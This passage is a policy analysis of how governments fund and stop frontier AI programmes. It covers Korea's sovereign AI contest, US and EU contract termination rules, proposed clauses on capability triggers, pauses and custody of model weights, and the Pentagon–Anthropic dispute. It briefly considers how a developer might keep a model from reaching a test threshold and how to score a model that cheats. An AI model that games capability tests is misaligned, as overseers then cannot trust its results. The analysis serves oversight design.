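Ryu dismissed complaints that the ministry was confusing the companies, and pointed to the application guidelines. The guidelines already stated that support could be "adjusted, and may be suspended, depending on the government's budget situation", Korea JoongAng Daily reported.

That clause gives the ministry a great deal of freedom, and the teams had agreed to it. But the ministry's budget was due to rise by about a quarter, and it had changed its view of what Korea needed. A company challenging a cut in support could argue that a shift in policy is not a budget problem, although a finance official could reply that every policy competes for the same budget.

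The finalists may lose support even if nobody uses the clause. According to Nam, Ryu said both finalists would still get 1,000 processors each throughout 2027 and could either join the frontier project or concentrate on industrial models. In a transcript of the same briefing, published by 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*, Ryu was more cautious, saying the ministry was still considering whether to support them as planned. The ministry had also set aside no separate processor budget for the contest and had requested only the contest's staff costs for 2027. The finalists would presumably need a share of the frontier project's processors, and in early October the ministry had no specific plan for distributing those.

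The ministry recognised that it owed the finalists something for relying on its promises. It was considering giving them some incentive or priority in the frontier project, but Ryu did not want this to distort the choice of developer. These aims conflict, because a meaningful advantage for the finalists will discourage other applicants, while a token one will show companies that winning a government contest may not be worth much.

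### What 4.7 trillion won of equity would buy

The state-owned Korea Development Bank will review the frontier investment before the state becomes a shareholder. By late October, ministers had still not decided whether to use a special purpose company or how large the public share would be.

That share depends on how much the private partners invest. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, described a company with 16 trillion won of capital, about 5 trillion from the government and 11 trillion from private investors. If ownership were proportional to investment, the state would own about 31%. If private investors only matched the public money, the state would own half.

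Neither stake would normally let the ministry halt a project alone. Korean company law requires two-thirds of the votes cast for major decisions such as winding up a company. An owner with half the votes could block such a decision but not force one through, and an owner with 31% could not even block it if all the shareholders voted. But in the contest, the ministry can drop a team after a poor evaluation. If it wants similar power over a frontier training run, it will have to negotiate for it with the other shareholders before it invests.

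With a single pooled company, the ministry would also have no other team to carry on if it ended that company's funding, whereas NASA still had one when it ended Rocketplane Kistler's.

### The critics and the ministry's answers

Some critics thought the government should have foreseen the problem. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, pointed out that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the ministry designed the contest. Ryu answered that no expert could have predicted a year like 2026. He also credited the contest with helping a Korean model reach third place in Artificial Analysis's global rankings. A year earlier, he recalled, the country had been badly short of processors and few of its companies were trying to build their own models.

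Ryu's defence is only partly convincing. Officials could not have predicted how good Mythos would be, but they knew the frontier would move, because they had defined their target as a percentage of it. They could have decided in advance what to do if the gap widened.

Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, raised a more practical objection to running both tracks. He told Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that once a frontier-level model exists, companies and public agencies will probably use that instead. Bae answered that industry also needs models chosen for their cost, speed, security and specialisation. Both could be right, since a hospital that cannot send patient data off-site may prefer a smaller model, while an office choosing a general assistant has less reason to.

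Park criticised how the government had made the decision, claiming that the ministry had secured 4.7 trillion won with a three-page explanation and that officials had discarded a draft proposal after presenting it, according to 송, in *박정하 "李정부 프론티어 AI 사업, 3쪽 자료로 예산 4조…AI 대장동 의문*. 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의* reported that Bae said he had proposed the project himself and conceded that some of the minutes had not been written up. The ministry offered to let lawmakers read the draft budget but would not hand over copies, because the budget authorities objected. Without those records, later reviewers will struggle to establish what the ministry promised and which assumptions turned out to be wrong.

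The goal remains unsettled. In October Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies and aimed for something close to the best Chinese models. Three weeks later Bae spoke of a model good enough to respond to Mythos, which he admitted Korea had no access to. In November President Lee promised "world-leading performance". A model could meet Ryu's goal but fall short of the president's, so someone needs to choose a standard before the first review.

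The ministry originally planned to choose the two finalists by the end of 2026, and Nam reported that date. Korea JoongAng Daily, Lee and 이 (2026), in *[일문일답] 독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진* all gave February 2027, so the evaluation has probably been delayed. The frontier project should start at about the same time or in March.

Parliament's December budget gave the ministry 81.5 billion won more than the government had requested, according to 세계일보's *과기정통부 2027년 예산 29.7조…정부 R&D 39.4조*. The ministry had planned to outline the application rules in October and open applications once the budget was final. It does not appear to have published them by early December.

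### Stopping after each phase under European law

European governments have two established ways to fund developers in phases. One is the innovation partnership, which the EU's 2014 procurement directive created for products that nobody sells yet. A public buyer pays one or more developers to do the research, in instalments tied to intermediate targets, and can then buy the result if it meets the agreed performance and cost. After each phase the buyer may end the partnership or drop individual partners, but only if the original procurement documents allowed this and set the conditions.

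Pre-commercial procurement covers only research and development. The buyer hires several companies at once, usually to produce designs, then prototypes, then a small batch for testing, and keeps only the best after each phase. Losing companies get no contract for the next phase, so the buyer doesn't have to terminate one. The developers normally keep the intellectual property. SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, runs similar staged competitions in which a jury decides which teams continue.

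| | South Korea's contest | Innovation partnership | Pre-commercial procurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a developer leaves | Ministry ends its support after a round | Buyer ends its contract after a phase | Buyer awards it no further phase |
| Basis for the decision | Scores, plus the originality rule | Conditions in the procurement documents | Evaluation at the end of the phase |
| What a finalist can expect | Processors for 2027, on terms still unsettled | A purchase, if the product meets the agreed terms | A chance to compete for any later purchase |

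The Korean contest is closest to pre-commercial procurement. A European official would recognise Bae's reason for inviting new applications. A company that wins a small research contract has not necessarily earned a very large one, so the buyer has to hold another competition. An innovation partnership can avoid that second competition, but only for the product it was set up to develop. EU law also restricts major changes to a contract after its award, and a tenfold increase in processors to pursue a different goal would almost certainly be a major change.

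A European buyer in the ministry's position might therefore also have had to start again. Under an innovation partnership, however, it would have had to state its grounds for stopping in advance. A clause about the "budget situation" might formally meet that requirement, but a developer could learn almost nothing from it about which results would put its support at risk. The ministry can still write more specific conditions for the frontier project, including a safety test that a model must pass before its developer can publish the weights.

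## Contract clauses that stop or redirect a programme

South Korea's science ministry reserved its right to withdraw in a single sentence about the budget. An American agency that signs an ordinary procurement contract gets several ways to withdraw, most of them without negotiating. Drafters wrote these clauses with ships, software and office cleaning in mind, so some suit an AI training run better than others.

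The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) currently exists in two versions, the official text and a plain-language rewrite that the FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, began publishing in 2025. Virtually every agency has adopted the rewrite through class deviations, which let an agency depart from the official text in all its contracts, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). By 18 September 2026 the council had proposed eight of the twelve rules it needs to replace the official text, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). In November a White House budget official said the overhaul was still "in the middle of being completed", according to MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026). The rules on changes and terminations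 described below come from the rewrite because agencies now use it.

### Six ways to step in

The table lists six devices from mildest to strongest. The contracting officer, who has authority to sign and alter the contract, controls all of them, although a legislature can force the third by refusing to approve the money.

| Device | How fast it works | What the government owes | What the developer can contest |
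|---|---|---|---|
| Change order | At once | A fair adjustment to price and schedule | The adjustment, and whether the change was within the contract's scope |
| Stop-work order | At once, normally for up to 90 days | Reasonable costs of the interruption | The amount |
| Funding limit | When the allotted money runs out | Approved costs up to the limit | Which costs count |
| Option not taken up | On the day the current period ends | Payment for work already ordered | Almost nothing |
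| Termination for convenience | On the date in the notice, often immediately | Work done, profit on that work, and closing costs | The amount, and very rarely the decision |
| Termination for default | Usually after 10 days' notice; no notice for late delivery | On a fixed-price contract, only the price of accepted work | The decision itself |

A change order lets the contracting officer alter certain features of the work, such as the specification, without the developer's agreement. For example, if an agency decides that a model must run on a closed network, the developer has to start adapting it and negotiate the extra cost afterwards. Part 43 of the *FAR Overhaul* requires the change to stay within the scope of the contract, while the official text, *Subpart 43.2* (2026), uses the slightly looser phrase "general scope". An order to build a different and much larger model would be out of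 scope under either wording, and the agency would normally have to hold a new competition.

Officials other than the contracting officer may not order changes, or even encourage a developer to do work that would need one. This is easy to forget in an AI project, where government scientists may talk to the developer's engineers every day. If a scientist casually suggests skipping a test, the developer should report it to the contracting officer in writing. The officer can then confirm the change, cancel it or reply that nothing has changed.

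A stop-work order is the only device on the list designed for a government that has not yet decided whether to continue the work. Under the FAR's standard clause, the contracting officer can halt all or part of the work for 90 days, or longer if both sides agree. Before the period ends, the officer must either let the work resume or terminate it. The clause has traditionally been optional, so the government can rely on it only if the contract includes it.

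Funding limits mostly apply to cost-reimbursement contracts. Suppose a project should cost 100 and the agency has allotted 60 so far. Under the standard clause, the developer must warn the agency when it expects its total costs to reach 45 (75% of the allotment) within the next 60 days. If no more money arrives, the developer can stop at 60, even if it has received a change order in the meantime. This protects the budget, but the money may run out in the middle of a training run, before the project has produced much of use. An agency would do better to set each limit at a point where the developer has a finished trial model.

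An option gives the government the right to buy another year, or a larger quantity, on terms agreed at the start. If the contracting officer does nothing, the work ends, so an option works as a "stop unless approved" rule. It can also end a good programme by accident, for example if it expires during a government shutdown because nobody is at work to sign for it. A rule proposed in September 2026 would let agencies and contractors agree to postpone such deadlines, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026). The proposal would also remove a general five-year cap on contracts and leave only the limits in statute, so agencies could use more option years in a row.

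### Ending the contract

Termination for convenience lets the government end a contract even if the developer has done nothing wrong. Under Part 49 of the *FAR Overhaul*, the contracting officer only has to decide that ending it is in the government's interest. The developer receives written notice, stops work, cancels related subcontracts and looks after any government property.

The officer can also end part of a contract. An agency could cancel a large training run and keep paying the developer to test the model it already has. The developer may then ask for a higher price for the remaining work, because that work must now cover overheads that were previously split between the two jobs.

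A termination is harder to reverse than a stop-work order. The government can revive a terminated contract only if it still needs the work, would benefit from reviving it, and has the developer's written consent. After a stop-work order, the contracting officer can restart the work without that consent. A funder waiting for test results should therefore use a stop-work order first.

The standard termination notice tells the contractor to stop all work, except on unfinished work or materials that it wishes to "retain and continue for your own account". This exception is sensible for a half-built truck, which somebody else may want to buy. But it also means that an AI developer may be able to finish training a model with its own money, so the notice ends the government's purchase but may not stop the training.

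The contracting officer can terminate a contract for default only if the developer misses a delivery date, breaks another term or makes so little progress that the contract is at risk. Except in cases of late delivery, the officer normally gives the developer at least 10 days to fix the problem. The officer must also consider the developer's explanation, how urgently the government needs the work, whether anyone else can supply it, and how essential the developer is to other government programmes. Because only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, the last two considerations will often favour keeping the contract.

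The grounds for default, like Nunn-McCurdy's cost trigger, do not include danger. If a model arrived on time and met its specification but proved dangerous, the government could end the contract only for convenience and would have to pay the developer a profit on the work, unless the contract had made safety a requirement.

### What a settlement costs

Suppose a fixed-price contract is worth 100. The developer has spent 45, the government has paid it 30 in progress payments, and no finished product has been delivered. The two sides agree on a 10% profit for the work done, and closing the contract costs another 2. The developer is entitled to

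45 + 4.5 + 2 = 51.5,

of which it already has 30, so it receives a further 21.5. The government has spent 51.5 on a contract worth 100 and saves 48.5.

The developer gets none of the profit it expected to make on the other half of the job. The 10% is also negotiable, because the official who settles the contract can use any reasonable method to set a fair profit. The factors include how difficult the work was, how well the developer did it and what both sides expected when they signed.

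If the developer was heading for a loss, it receives less. Suppose that finishing the job would have cost it another 75, for a total of 120 against a price of 100. The settlement then includes no profit, and the government pays only 100/120 of the costs so far:

45 × (100 ÷ 120) + 2 = 39.5.

The adjustment stops the developer from escaping a bad bargain at public expense, but it also gives the developer a reason to underestimate the cost of finishing. If the developer can persuade the government that only 45 remained to be spent, it collects its profit as well as its full costs. The government may find that estimate hard to challenge when nobody has tried that kind of training run before.

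The next table adds two cases. In the first, the government has to pay 25 for computing leases that the developer cannot cancel. In the second, the government ends the original contract for default.

| | Convenience | Convenience, with 25 of leases | Convenience, loss-making contract | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for work done | 45 | 45 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Profit | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Leases | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
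| Closing costs | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 51.5 | 76.5 | 39.5 | 0 |
| Still to pay, after the first 30 | 21.5 | 46.5 | 9.5 | −30 |
| Government saves, out of 100 | 48.5 | 23.5 | 60.5 | 100 |

In the default column, the developer has to return the 30. The government can also buy the same work elsewhere and charge the developer for the difference. If a replacement costs 120, the developer pays another 20 on top of the 45 it has already spent, so it loses at least 65. A termination for convenience would have left it with a profit of 4.5.

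A default hurts the developer far less under a cost-reimbursement contract, because the developer still recovers its allowable costs, with a smaller fee, and does not pay for a replacement. The government has good reason to agree to these terms when nobody knows whether the work is possible, but under them the threat of default does little to discipline the developer.

A settlement takes time, since the developer currently has up to a year to submit its claim. The government pays no interest on the agreed amount, but it can advance much of the money while talks continue. The money the government saves can be released much sooner, because the official handling the settlement must estimate its cost within 30 days of the notice and recommend releasing the rest.

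The FAR Council wants to speed up these settlements. A rule it proposed in June 2026 would give developers 90 days to submit a claim and let officials decide case by case whether to audit a large one. OMB (2026), the White House budget office, says the new approach to audits is already saving months on lower-risk settlements. The lawyers Levy, Witwer and Matsuda, writing for Inside Government Contracts, warned that developers short of time may file incomplete claims or pad them with estimates, which would lead to more disputes. They also noted that a developer would still have to settle with all its subcontractors first.

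These calculations do not apply to contracts for commercial products and services, which would include many subscriptions to a finished model. Under the standard commercial termination clause, the government pays a share of the price equal to the share of the work done, plus reasonable charges that result from the termination. An agency that ends a one-year subscription after six months might therefore owe a little more than half the price.

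### Leases that outlast the contract

The leases in the example halve what the government saves by stopping, which can change its decision. Suppose officials now believe the finished model will be worth only 30. Without the leases, they should stop, because stopping saves 48.5. With the leases, it saves only 23.5, so they should finish the model, although it is still worth only 30. If the leases reach 48.5, stopping saves nothing.

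Under the FAR, a settlement cannot raise the developer's total payments, excluding closing costs, above the contract price. The government could therefore pay at most 102 in this example, slightly more than the price of finishing.

The government might not owe the full 25. Under the FAR's long-standing rule on termination costs, it generally covers rent on an unexpired lease if the developer reasonably needed the property for the contract. The developer must also make a reasonable effort to cancel the lease, transfer it or reduce its cost. A company with many customers could probably use the spare processors for other work the next day. If that use were worth 15, the charge would fall to 10 and the government's saving would rise to 38.5. A consortium that rented the processors for a single national model would find it harder to reuse them.

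The government's bill for ending a contract could also differ greatly depending on whether the developer leased machines or bought computing as a service from a cloud company, even if the processors and the work were identical. Buying the service could count as a subcontract, and developers are supposed to protect themselves by putting termination clauses in their subcontracts. If a developer signs a three-year cloud deal without such a clause, the government owes no more than it would have with a proper one, and the developer may have to cover the rest. The cloud company has no direct contractual claim on the government.

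An agency can find this out before it signs by asking what computing the developer has committed to, for how long and under what kind of agreement. In the example, more than half of what the government would save by stopping depends on the answer.

### When the parties write their own exit

Most of these rules do not apply under an other transaction agreement (OT), where the parties negotiate their own exit terms. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that the Contract Disputes Act, which gives contractors a standard route for claims against the government, does not apply either. The parties can copy the Act's procedures into their agreement but are not required to.

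Omitting a termination clause from an other transaction (OT) agreement could be expensive for the government. Since *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), courts have been willing to read a missing termination-for-convenience clause into an ordinary federal contract. That decision relied on procurement regulations that required the clause, so the government could not count on courts to do the same for an OT.

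Without a termination-for-convenience clause, a government that cancelled might be in breach of contract. It would then normally have to pay the developer's lost profit, which the FAR's convenience rules exclude. In the worked example, the developer expected a profit of about 9 on the whole contract and receives 4.5 under the FAR, so a breach would cost the government only about 4.5 more. The difference could be much larger when the government is buying access to a finished model, because supplying it may cost the developer relatively little. If the government would have paid 100 and the developer would have spent 20 on running the model, cancelling on the first day could leave the government liable for 80.

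An OT can also give the developer a right to end the agreement, which a company under a standard federal contract does not have. Tillipman noted that a contractor in a dispute under a standard contract usually has to keep working and claim money later. A developer that objects to how officials use its model might want to withdraw it immediately, and the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was partly about who would decide on such uses. But she argued that termination is a poor way to control use, because it removes the whole system and happens only after the objectionable use. Termination has the same weaknesses for a government that discovers a developer has cut corners on safety, since the model already exists by the time the government ends the agreement.

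Under a multi-year contract, the government agrees to buy several years of work but has money only for the first, and promises compensation if it cancels the remaining years. The contract caps this compensation at a cancellation ceiling, which normally falls each year. Suppose a developer spends 40 on equipment at the start of a four-year contract and expects to recover 10 a year through its prices. The ceiling might be 30 after the first year, 20 after the second and 10 after the third.

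These ceilings apply only when the government cancels between contract years. If it ends the work during a year, the ordinary termination rules apply. The developer must show that it has costs left to recover, so the government may pay less than the ceiling.

The ceiling sets the highest cost of leaving before anyone knows how the project will turn out, a figure reviewers rarely have. They can use it in the earlier calculation for staged funding, where a settlement above 40 made even a poor model cheaper to finish than to stop. A ministry might accept a ceiling above 40 because it lowers the annual price, without noticing that it has given up its reason to hold a review.

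### Stops that end up in court

American courts seldom overturn a termination for convenience. The most important exception is *Torncello v. United States*, which the Court of Claims decided in 1982. The Navy had given a company a contract that included pest control at Navy housing, although it already knew it could get that work done for less. It then sent the work elsewhere and, when the company sued, relied on the convenience clause. The court rejected this defence because the government would have made no real promise if it could commit to work it never meant to order and then owe nothing.

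For some years, contractors argued that under *Torncello* the government could end a contract only if circumstances had changed since it signed. In 1996 a federal appeals court rejected that reading in *Krygoski Construction v. United States*. The Army Corps of Engineers had hired Krygoski to demolish buildings at a disused military site, found far more asbestos than it had estimated, and ended the contract to hold a new competition. The court upheld the termination. It limited *Torncello* to cases in which the government never intended to keep its promise, and otherwise required a contractor to prove bad faith or a clear abuse of discretion. Courts presume that officials act in good faith, so this is very hard to prove.

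A ministry that ended a contract because frontier research had moved on would easily pass this test. A developer would have a better case if it could show that officials had signed only to keep it away from a rival, or had ended the contract to punish it for something unrelated to the work. Even then, the developer would normally win compensation, but the programme would stay closed.

Termination for default is much riskier for the government, because the developer has strong reasons to contest it and the government has to prove that the developer failed. In January 1991 the Navy terminated its contract for the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft, after the work fell behind schedule and ran over budget. It demanded that the two contractors, McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics, return about $1.35 billion in progress payments. The companies replied that the government had withheld what it knew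 about stealth technology, a claim the courts could not properly examine without exposing military secrets. The case reached the Supreme Court in 2011 as *General Dynamics v. United States* and was not settled until January 2014, when the companies agreed to give the Navy aircraft and services worth $400 million.

The default termination stopped the A-12 from being built, which was what the Navy most wanted, and the 23 years of litigation that followed were about money. If a court finds that a contractor was not at fault, the termination normally becomes one for convenience and the government pays accordingly. A default notice therefore stops work as surely as a convenience notice, and the government's choice between them depends mostly on who it expects will have to pay in the end.

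A dispute over a frontier model could easily resemble the A-12 case, because the government might rely on classified tests to show that the model had failed, and the developer would want to see them. Officials who only need the work to stop should therefore consider carefully whether to allege fault.

### When a change needs a new competition

In Britain and the EU, redirecting a contract can be harder than ending it. Companies decide whether to bid based on a contract's published terms. If the buyer could later turn the contract into a different job, it could give a favoured supplier work that no other company had a chance to bid for.

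Under Britain's Procurement Act 2023, a buyer that wants to make a substantial change to a contract must hold a new competition unless an exception applies. A change is substantial if it lengthens or shortens the contract by more than 10%, materially changes its scope, or materially shifts the economic balance in the supplier's favour. The exceptions include changes that the original contract clearly provided for and changes that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, though unforeseeable changes must not raise the contract's value by more than 50%.

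Another exception covers known risks. If a buyer describes a risk when it first advertises the contract, and that risk later materialises and prevents satisfactory performance, the buyer can change the contract to deal with it. The same 50% limit applies. This exception could suit frontier AI because a British buyer could name an advance in the frontier as a known risk from the start, when it would be difficult to claim later that nobody foresaw one.

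The EU's 2014 procurement directive has similar limits. A change is substantial if, for example, it would have attracted other bidders or considerably extends the scope of the contract. The directive allows changes to a services contract of up to 10% of its value, but they must also stay below a fixed sum of a few hundred thousand euros at most, which is less than 1% of a €100 million contract.

The more useful exception is for review clauses, which allow a buyer to make a change of any size if the original documents provided for it in clear, precise and unequivocal terms and it does not alter the overall nature of the contract. A clause such as "The ministry may adjust the programme as technology develops" would probably be too vague. A clause that let the ministry double a developer's processors once a trial model passed a named test would have a much better chance. The buyer therefore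 has to plan for possible redirections before it chooses a supplier.

### Clauses that a frontier programme would have to add

The standard devices leave four gaps, and a funder could fill each with a clause of its own.

A capability trigger would require a pause when a model reached an agreed level on an agreed test, even if the developer had met every deadline. The parties would have to settle the details in advance, including who runs the test and how to score a model that cheats. Reaching the trigger should not count as a default, because a developer that stood to lose 65 instead of earning 4.5 would have a strong reason to make sure the model never reached that level on the test. If the contract covered the developer's costs and a modest profit after a pause or a stop, the developer could report the result without losing money. The contract could still treat hiding a result as a default.

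A clause suspending work pending tests would build on the stop-work order. Under the standard clause, an official has to decide to stop work, and the pause normally ends after 90 days whether or not the testers have finished. A frontier contract could make the suspension automatic and keep it in place until an agreed evaluator reported or a fixed deadline passed. It could also set a daily rate for idle staff and processors. At 5 a month, a 90-day pause would cost 15, almost a third of the 48.5 that the government would save by ending the contract. Most importantly, the clause would have to forbid the developer from continuing the same run at its own expense during the pause.

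The clause on custody of model weights differs most from ordinary procurement. On termination, the government can direct a contractor to hand over unfinished goods that the contract covers, and the contractor no longer has them, but a developer can hand over the weights and keep a copy. The contract would therefore need to limit where copies may exist, who can open them and what happens to them during a pause. It might, for instance, require that nobody can run the model unless the developer and the funder both agree. A developer that has put in most of the money will resist this, and a government that contributes a small share may not be able to insist.

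A cap on lease liability would limit what the government pays for computing after a stop. With a cap of 10, the saving in the example would be at least 38.5. The developer would charge for the extra risk, so the cap would not make the programme cheaper on average. If it expected a 30% chance of termination and had to cover the other 15 itself, it would want about 4.5 more. But the cap would give the developer a reason to look for leases it can cancel. It would also move part of the cost of stopping into the original price, so that part would no longer affect officials' decision about whether to stop.

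No published government contract with a frontier developer appears to contain all four clauses, although an unpublished one might. The contract language that OpenAI disclosed after its February 2026 deal with the Pentagon concerns what the models may be used for, with terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to Tillipman, OpenAI did not say what kind of agreement it was. OpenAI says that it keeps control of the safety systems and that the Pentagon can reach its models only through the cloud. This is a form of custody, but it leaves everything with the developer. EuroHPC JU's preliminary terms for its AI gigafactories give the public side more control, but only over the machines, not the models that customers train on them.

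## The Pentagon's agreements with four AI laboratories

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows how a government ends its work with a frontier developer. The department's July 2025 agreement with Anthropic, like those with Google, OpenAI and xAI, was to last two years and had a ceiling of $200 million. It was a prototype other transaction (OT) agreement, so the two sides had negotiated the exit terms themselves. Since September 2025 the Department of Defense has also called itself the Department of War, and the court cases use that name.

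### What the companies agreed to deliver

In September 2026, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. All four companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

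The companies also agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon. It could give them test data and brief them on its missions, the threats it faced and its plans for adopting AI. In return, they would report on how their models performed, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, and send engineers and policy experts to tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through a simulated crisis.

Another deliverable was risk forecasting, in which the companies would predict the dangers of their next models so that the Pentagon would not be surprised. This could be useful, since a developer sees a new model months before its customers do. But Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest in reporting on their own products, and that their forecasts so far have contained little evidence. The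 Intercept reported no clause that would require a review or a pause after a worrying forecast.

The Intercept reported the agreements' maximum values but no payment schedule or termination terms. Later amendments added deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions as military secrets or confidential business information. Outsiders therefore cannot work out what the department owed Anthropic when the department left their agreement. Even the full $200 million would have been about 0.02% of the Pentagon's annual budget of nearly $1 trillion, so the amount owed was probably not what made leaving difficult.

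An amendment to OpenAI's agreement, dated 27 February 2026, lets the company place its own engineers with military units. It includes a section called "System Oversight" that the government blacked out completely. The documents for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, which may include one.

### A model that rarely refuses

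An expanded version of the agreement, numbered P00003, would have required OpenAI to supply "mission models", defined as models for national security with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted that version.

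OpenAI says it never agreed to the wording. Its spokesperson says the Pentagon proposed it in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the signed agreement does not include it. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI, which would also be true if the two sides had signed the wording on 6 February and replaced it three weeks later. OpenAI's denial also covers earlier versions.

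The government has changed its account of which version it released. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and a Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version. Hours later the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard that, and days later said the document was not final. The lawyer promised the correct one without giving a date. Agencies do sometimes release the wrong draft, so the reversal proves little. The 27 February version has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted the text under it.

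By OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would seldom refuse requests, although OpenAI relies on its technical safeguards, including refusals, to enforce its limits on military use.

### Two uses Anthropic would not allow

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a version for national security work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

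In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow all lawful uses. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy in a memo requiring "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. Under such a term, a supplier cannot forbid anything the law permits.

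Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for companies tied to foreign adversaries, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The second threat treated Claude as essential, which is hard to reconcile with the first threat's treatment of it as too dangerous to use.

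Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal determination followed on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was still emailing Amodei about contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

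### The agreements that replaced it

OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Hegseth's post. The Intercept's documents indicate that OpenAI and the Pentagon made the deal by amending their 2025 prototype agreement. The Pentagon soon agreed to similar terms with Google and xAI.

OpenAI accepted "any lawful use". Its agreement refers to existing law and Pentagon policy on surveillance and autonomous weapons, whereas Anthropic had wanted its own prohibitions. After a public backlash, OpenAI announced on 2 March that it had added a sentence under which, consistent with applicable laws, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans.

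Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, found two weaknesses in that sentence. The government is the first to decide what the applicable laws allow, and the word "intentionally" might permit a search that collects information about Americans as a by-product of another task. OpenAI and Anthropic announced similar limits, but Anthropic wanted a say in what its limits meant, while OpenAI's wording leaves that mostly to the Pentagon.

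### What each side feared

The Pentagon argues that if a supplier can forbid a lawful use of its tool, a commander who relies on that tool during an operation may have to plan around a company's opinion of the mission. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would need to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. Elected officials and their appointees, rather than companies, answer for military decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made a version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the Pentagon must be able to make demands of a supplier it depends on.

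The Pentagon also had a reason to doubt how Anthropic would behave in a crisis. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, and the contractor as the software company Palantir. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designation that he did not object to that use. Michael wrote that the episode had still raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software.

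Anthropic answered that it had been open about its limits from the start and could not impose them without warning. It said it could not see what the military typed into Claude, and could not change or switch off a model already installed on the department's systems. The department and outside cloud companies tested every new version before approving it. If the Pentagon wanted a product without those two limits, it could buy one elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the move. In Anthropic's view, the government was punishing it for declining to sell such a product.

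The two sides were partly arguing about different versions of the model. Anthropic had a good answer about the one already installed, and by August the government had largely dropped its claim that the company kept a back door. The Pentagon's better argument was about the next version, because Anthropic would decide how to train it and the military could not keep using an old model forever. But that concern applies to every developer, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. The concern is therefore a stronger argument for having several suppliers than for treating one of them as a threat.

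### Why the Pentagon did more than end the agreement

The department did not need the designation to stop buying from Anthropic. When Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked it in March, she said in her order that the department did not have to use Anthropic's products and could switch to other suppliers by lawful means (Lin 2026).

Ending the July 2025 agreement would not have ended the military's use of Claude. As Tillipman explained, Claude was also running on classified networks inside Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for military operations. When a model is supplied through another company's software, the limits on its use may be in a commercial agreement between the two companies, which the Pentagon hasn't signed.

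The designation solved that problem because it applied to contractors as well. A standard clause in their contracts prohibits them from using a banned product "as part of the performance of the contract", according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It isn't clear whether that phrase covers a contractor that uses accounting software with Claude inside it, or one that shares staff between military and civilian work. Some contractors may decide it is simpler to drop Anthropic altogether, so Anthropic could lose customers the ban was never meant to cover.

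The Pentagon could instead have asked each main contractor to replace Claude where it mattered. That would have been slower, and officials would have had to find out which products used Claude. A government that wants to be able to stop using a model more easily could require contractors to disclose, before it signs a contract, which models their products contain.

### Two laws and two answers

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

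| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
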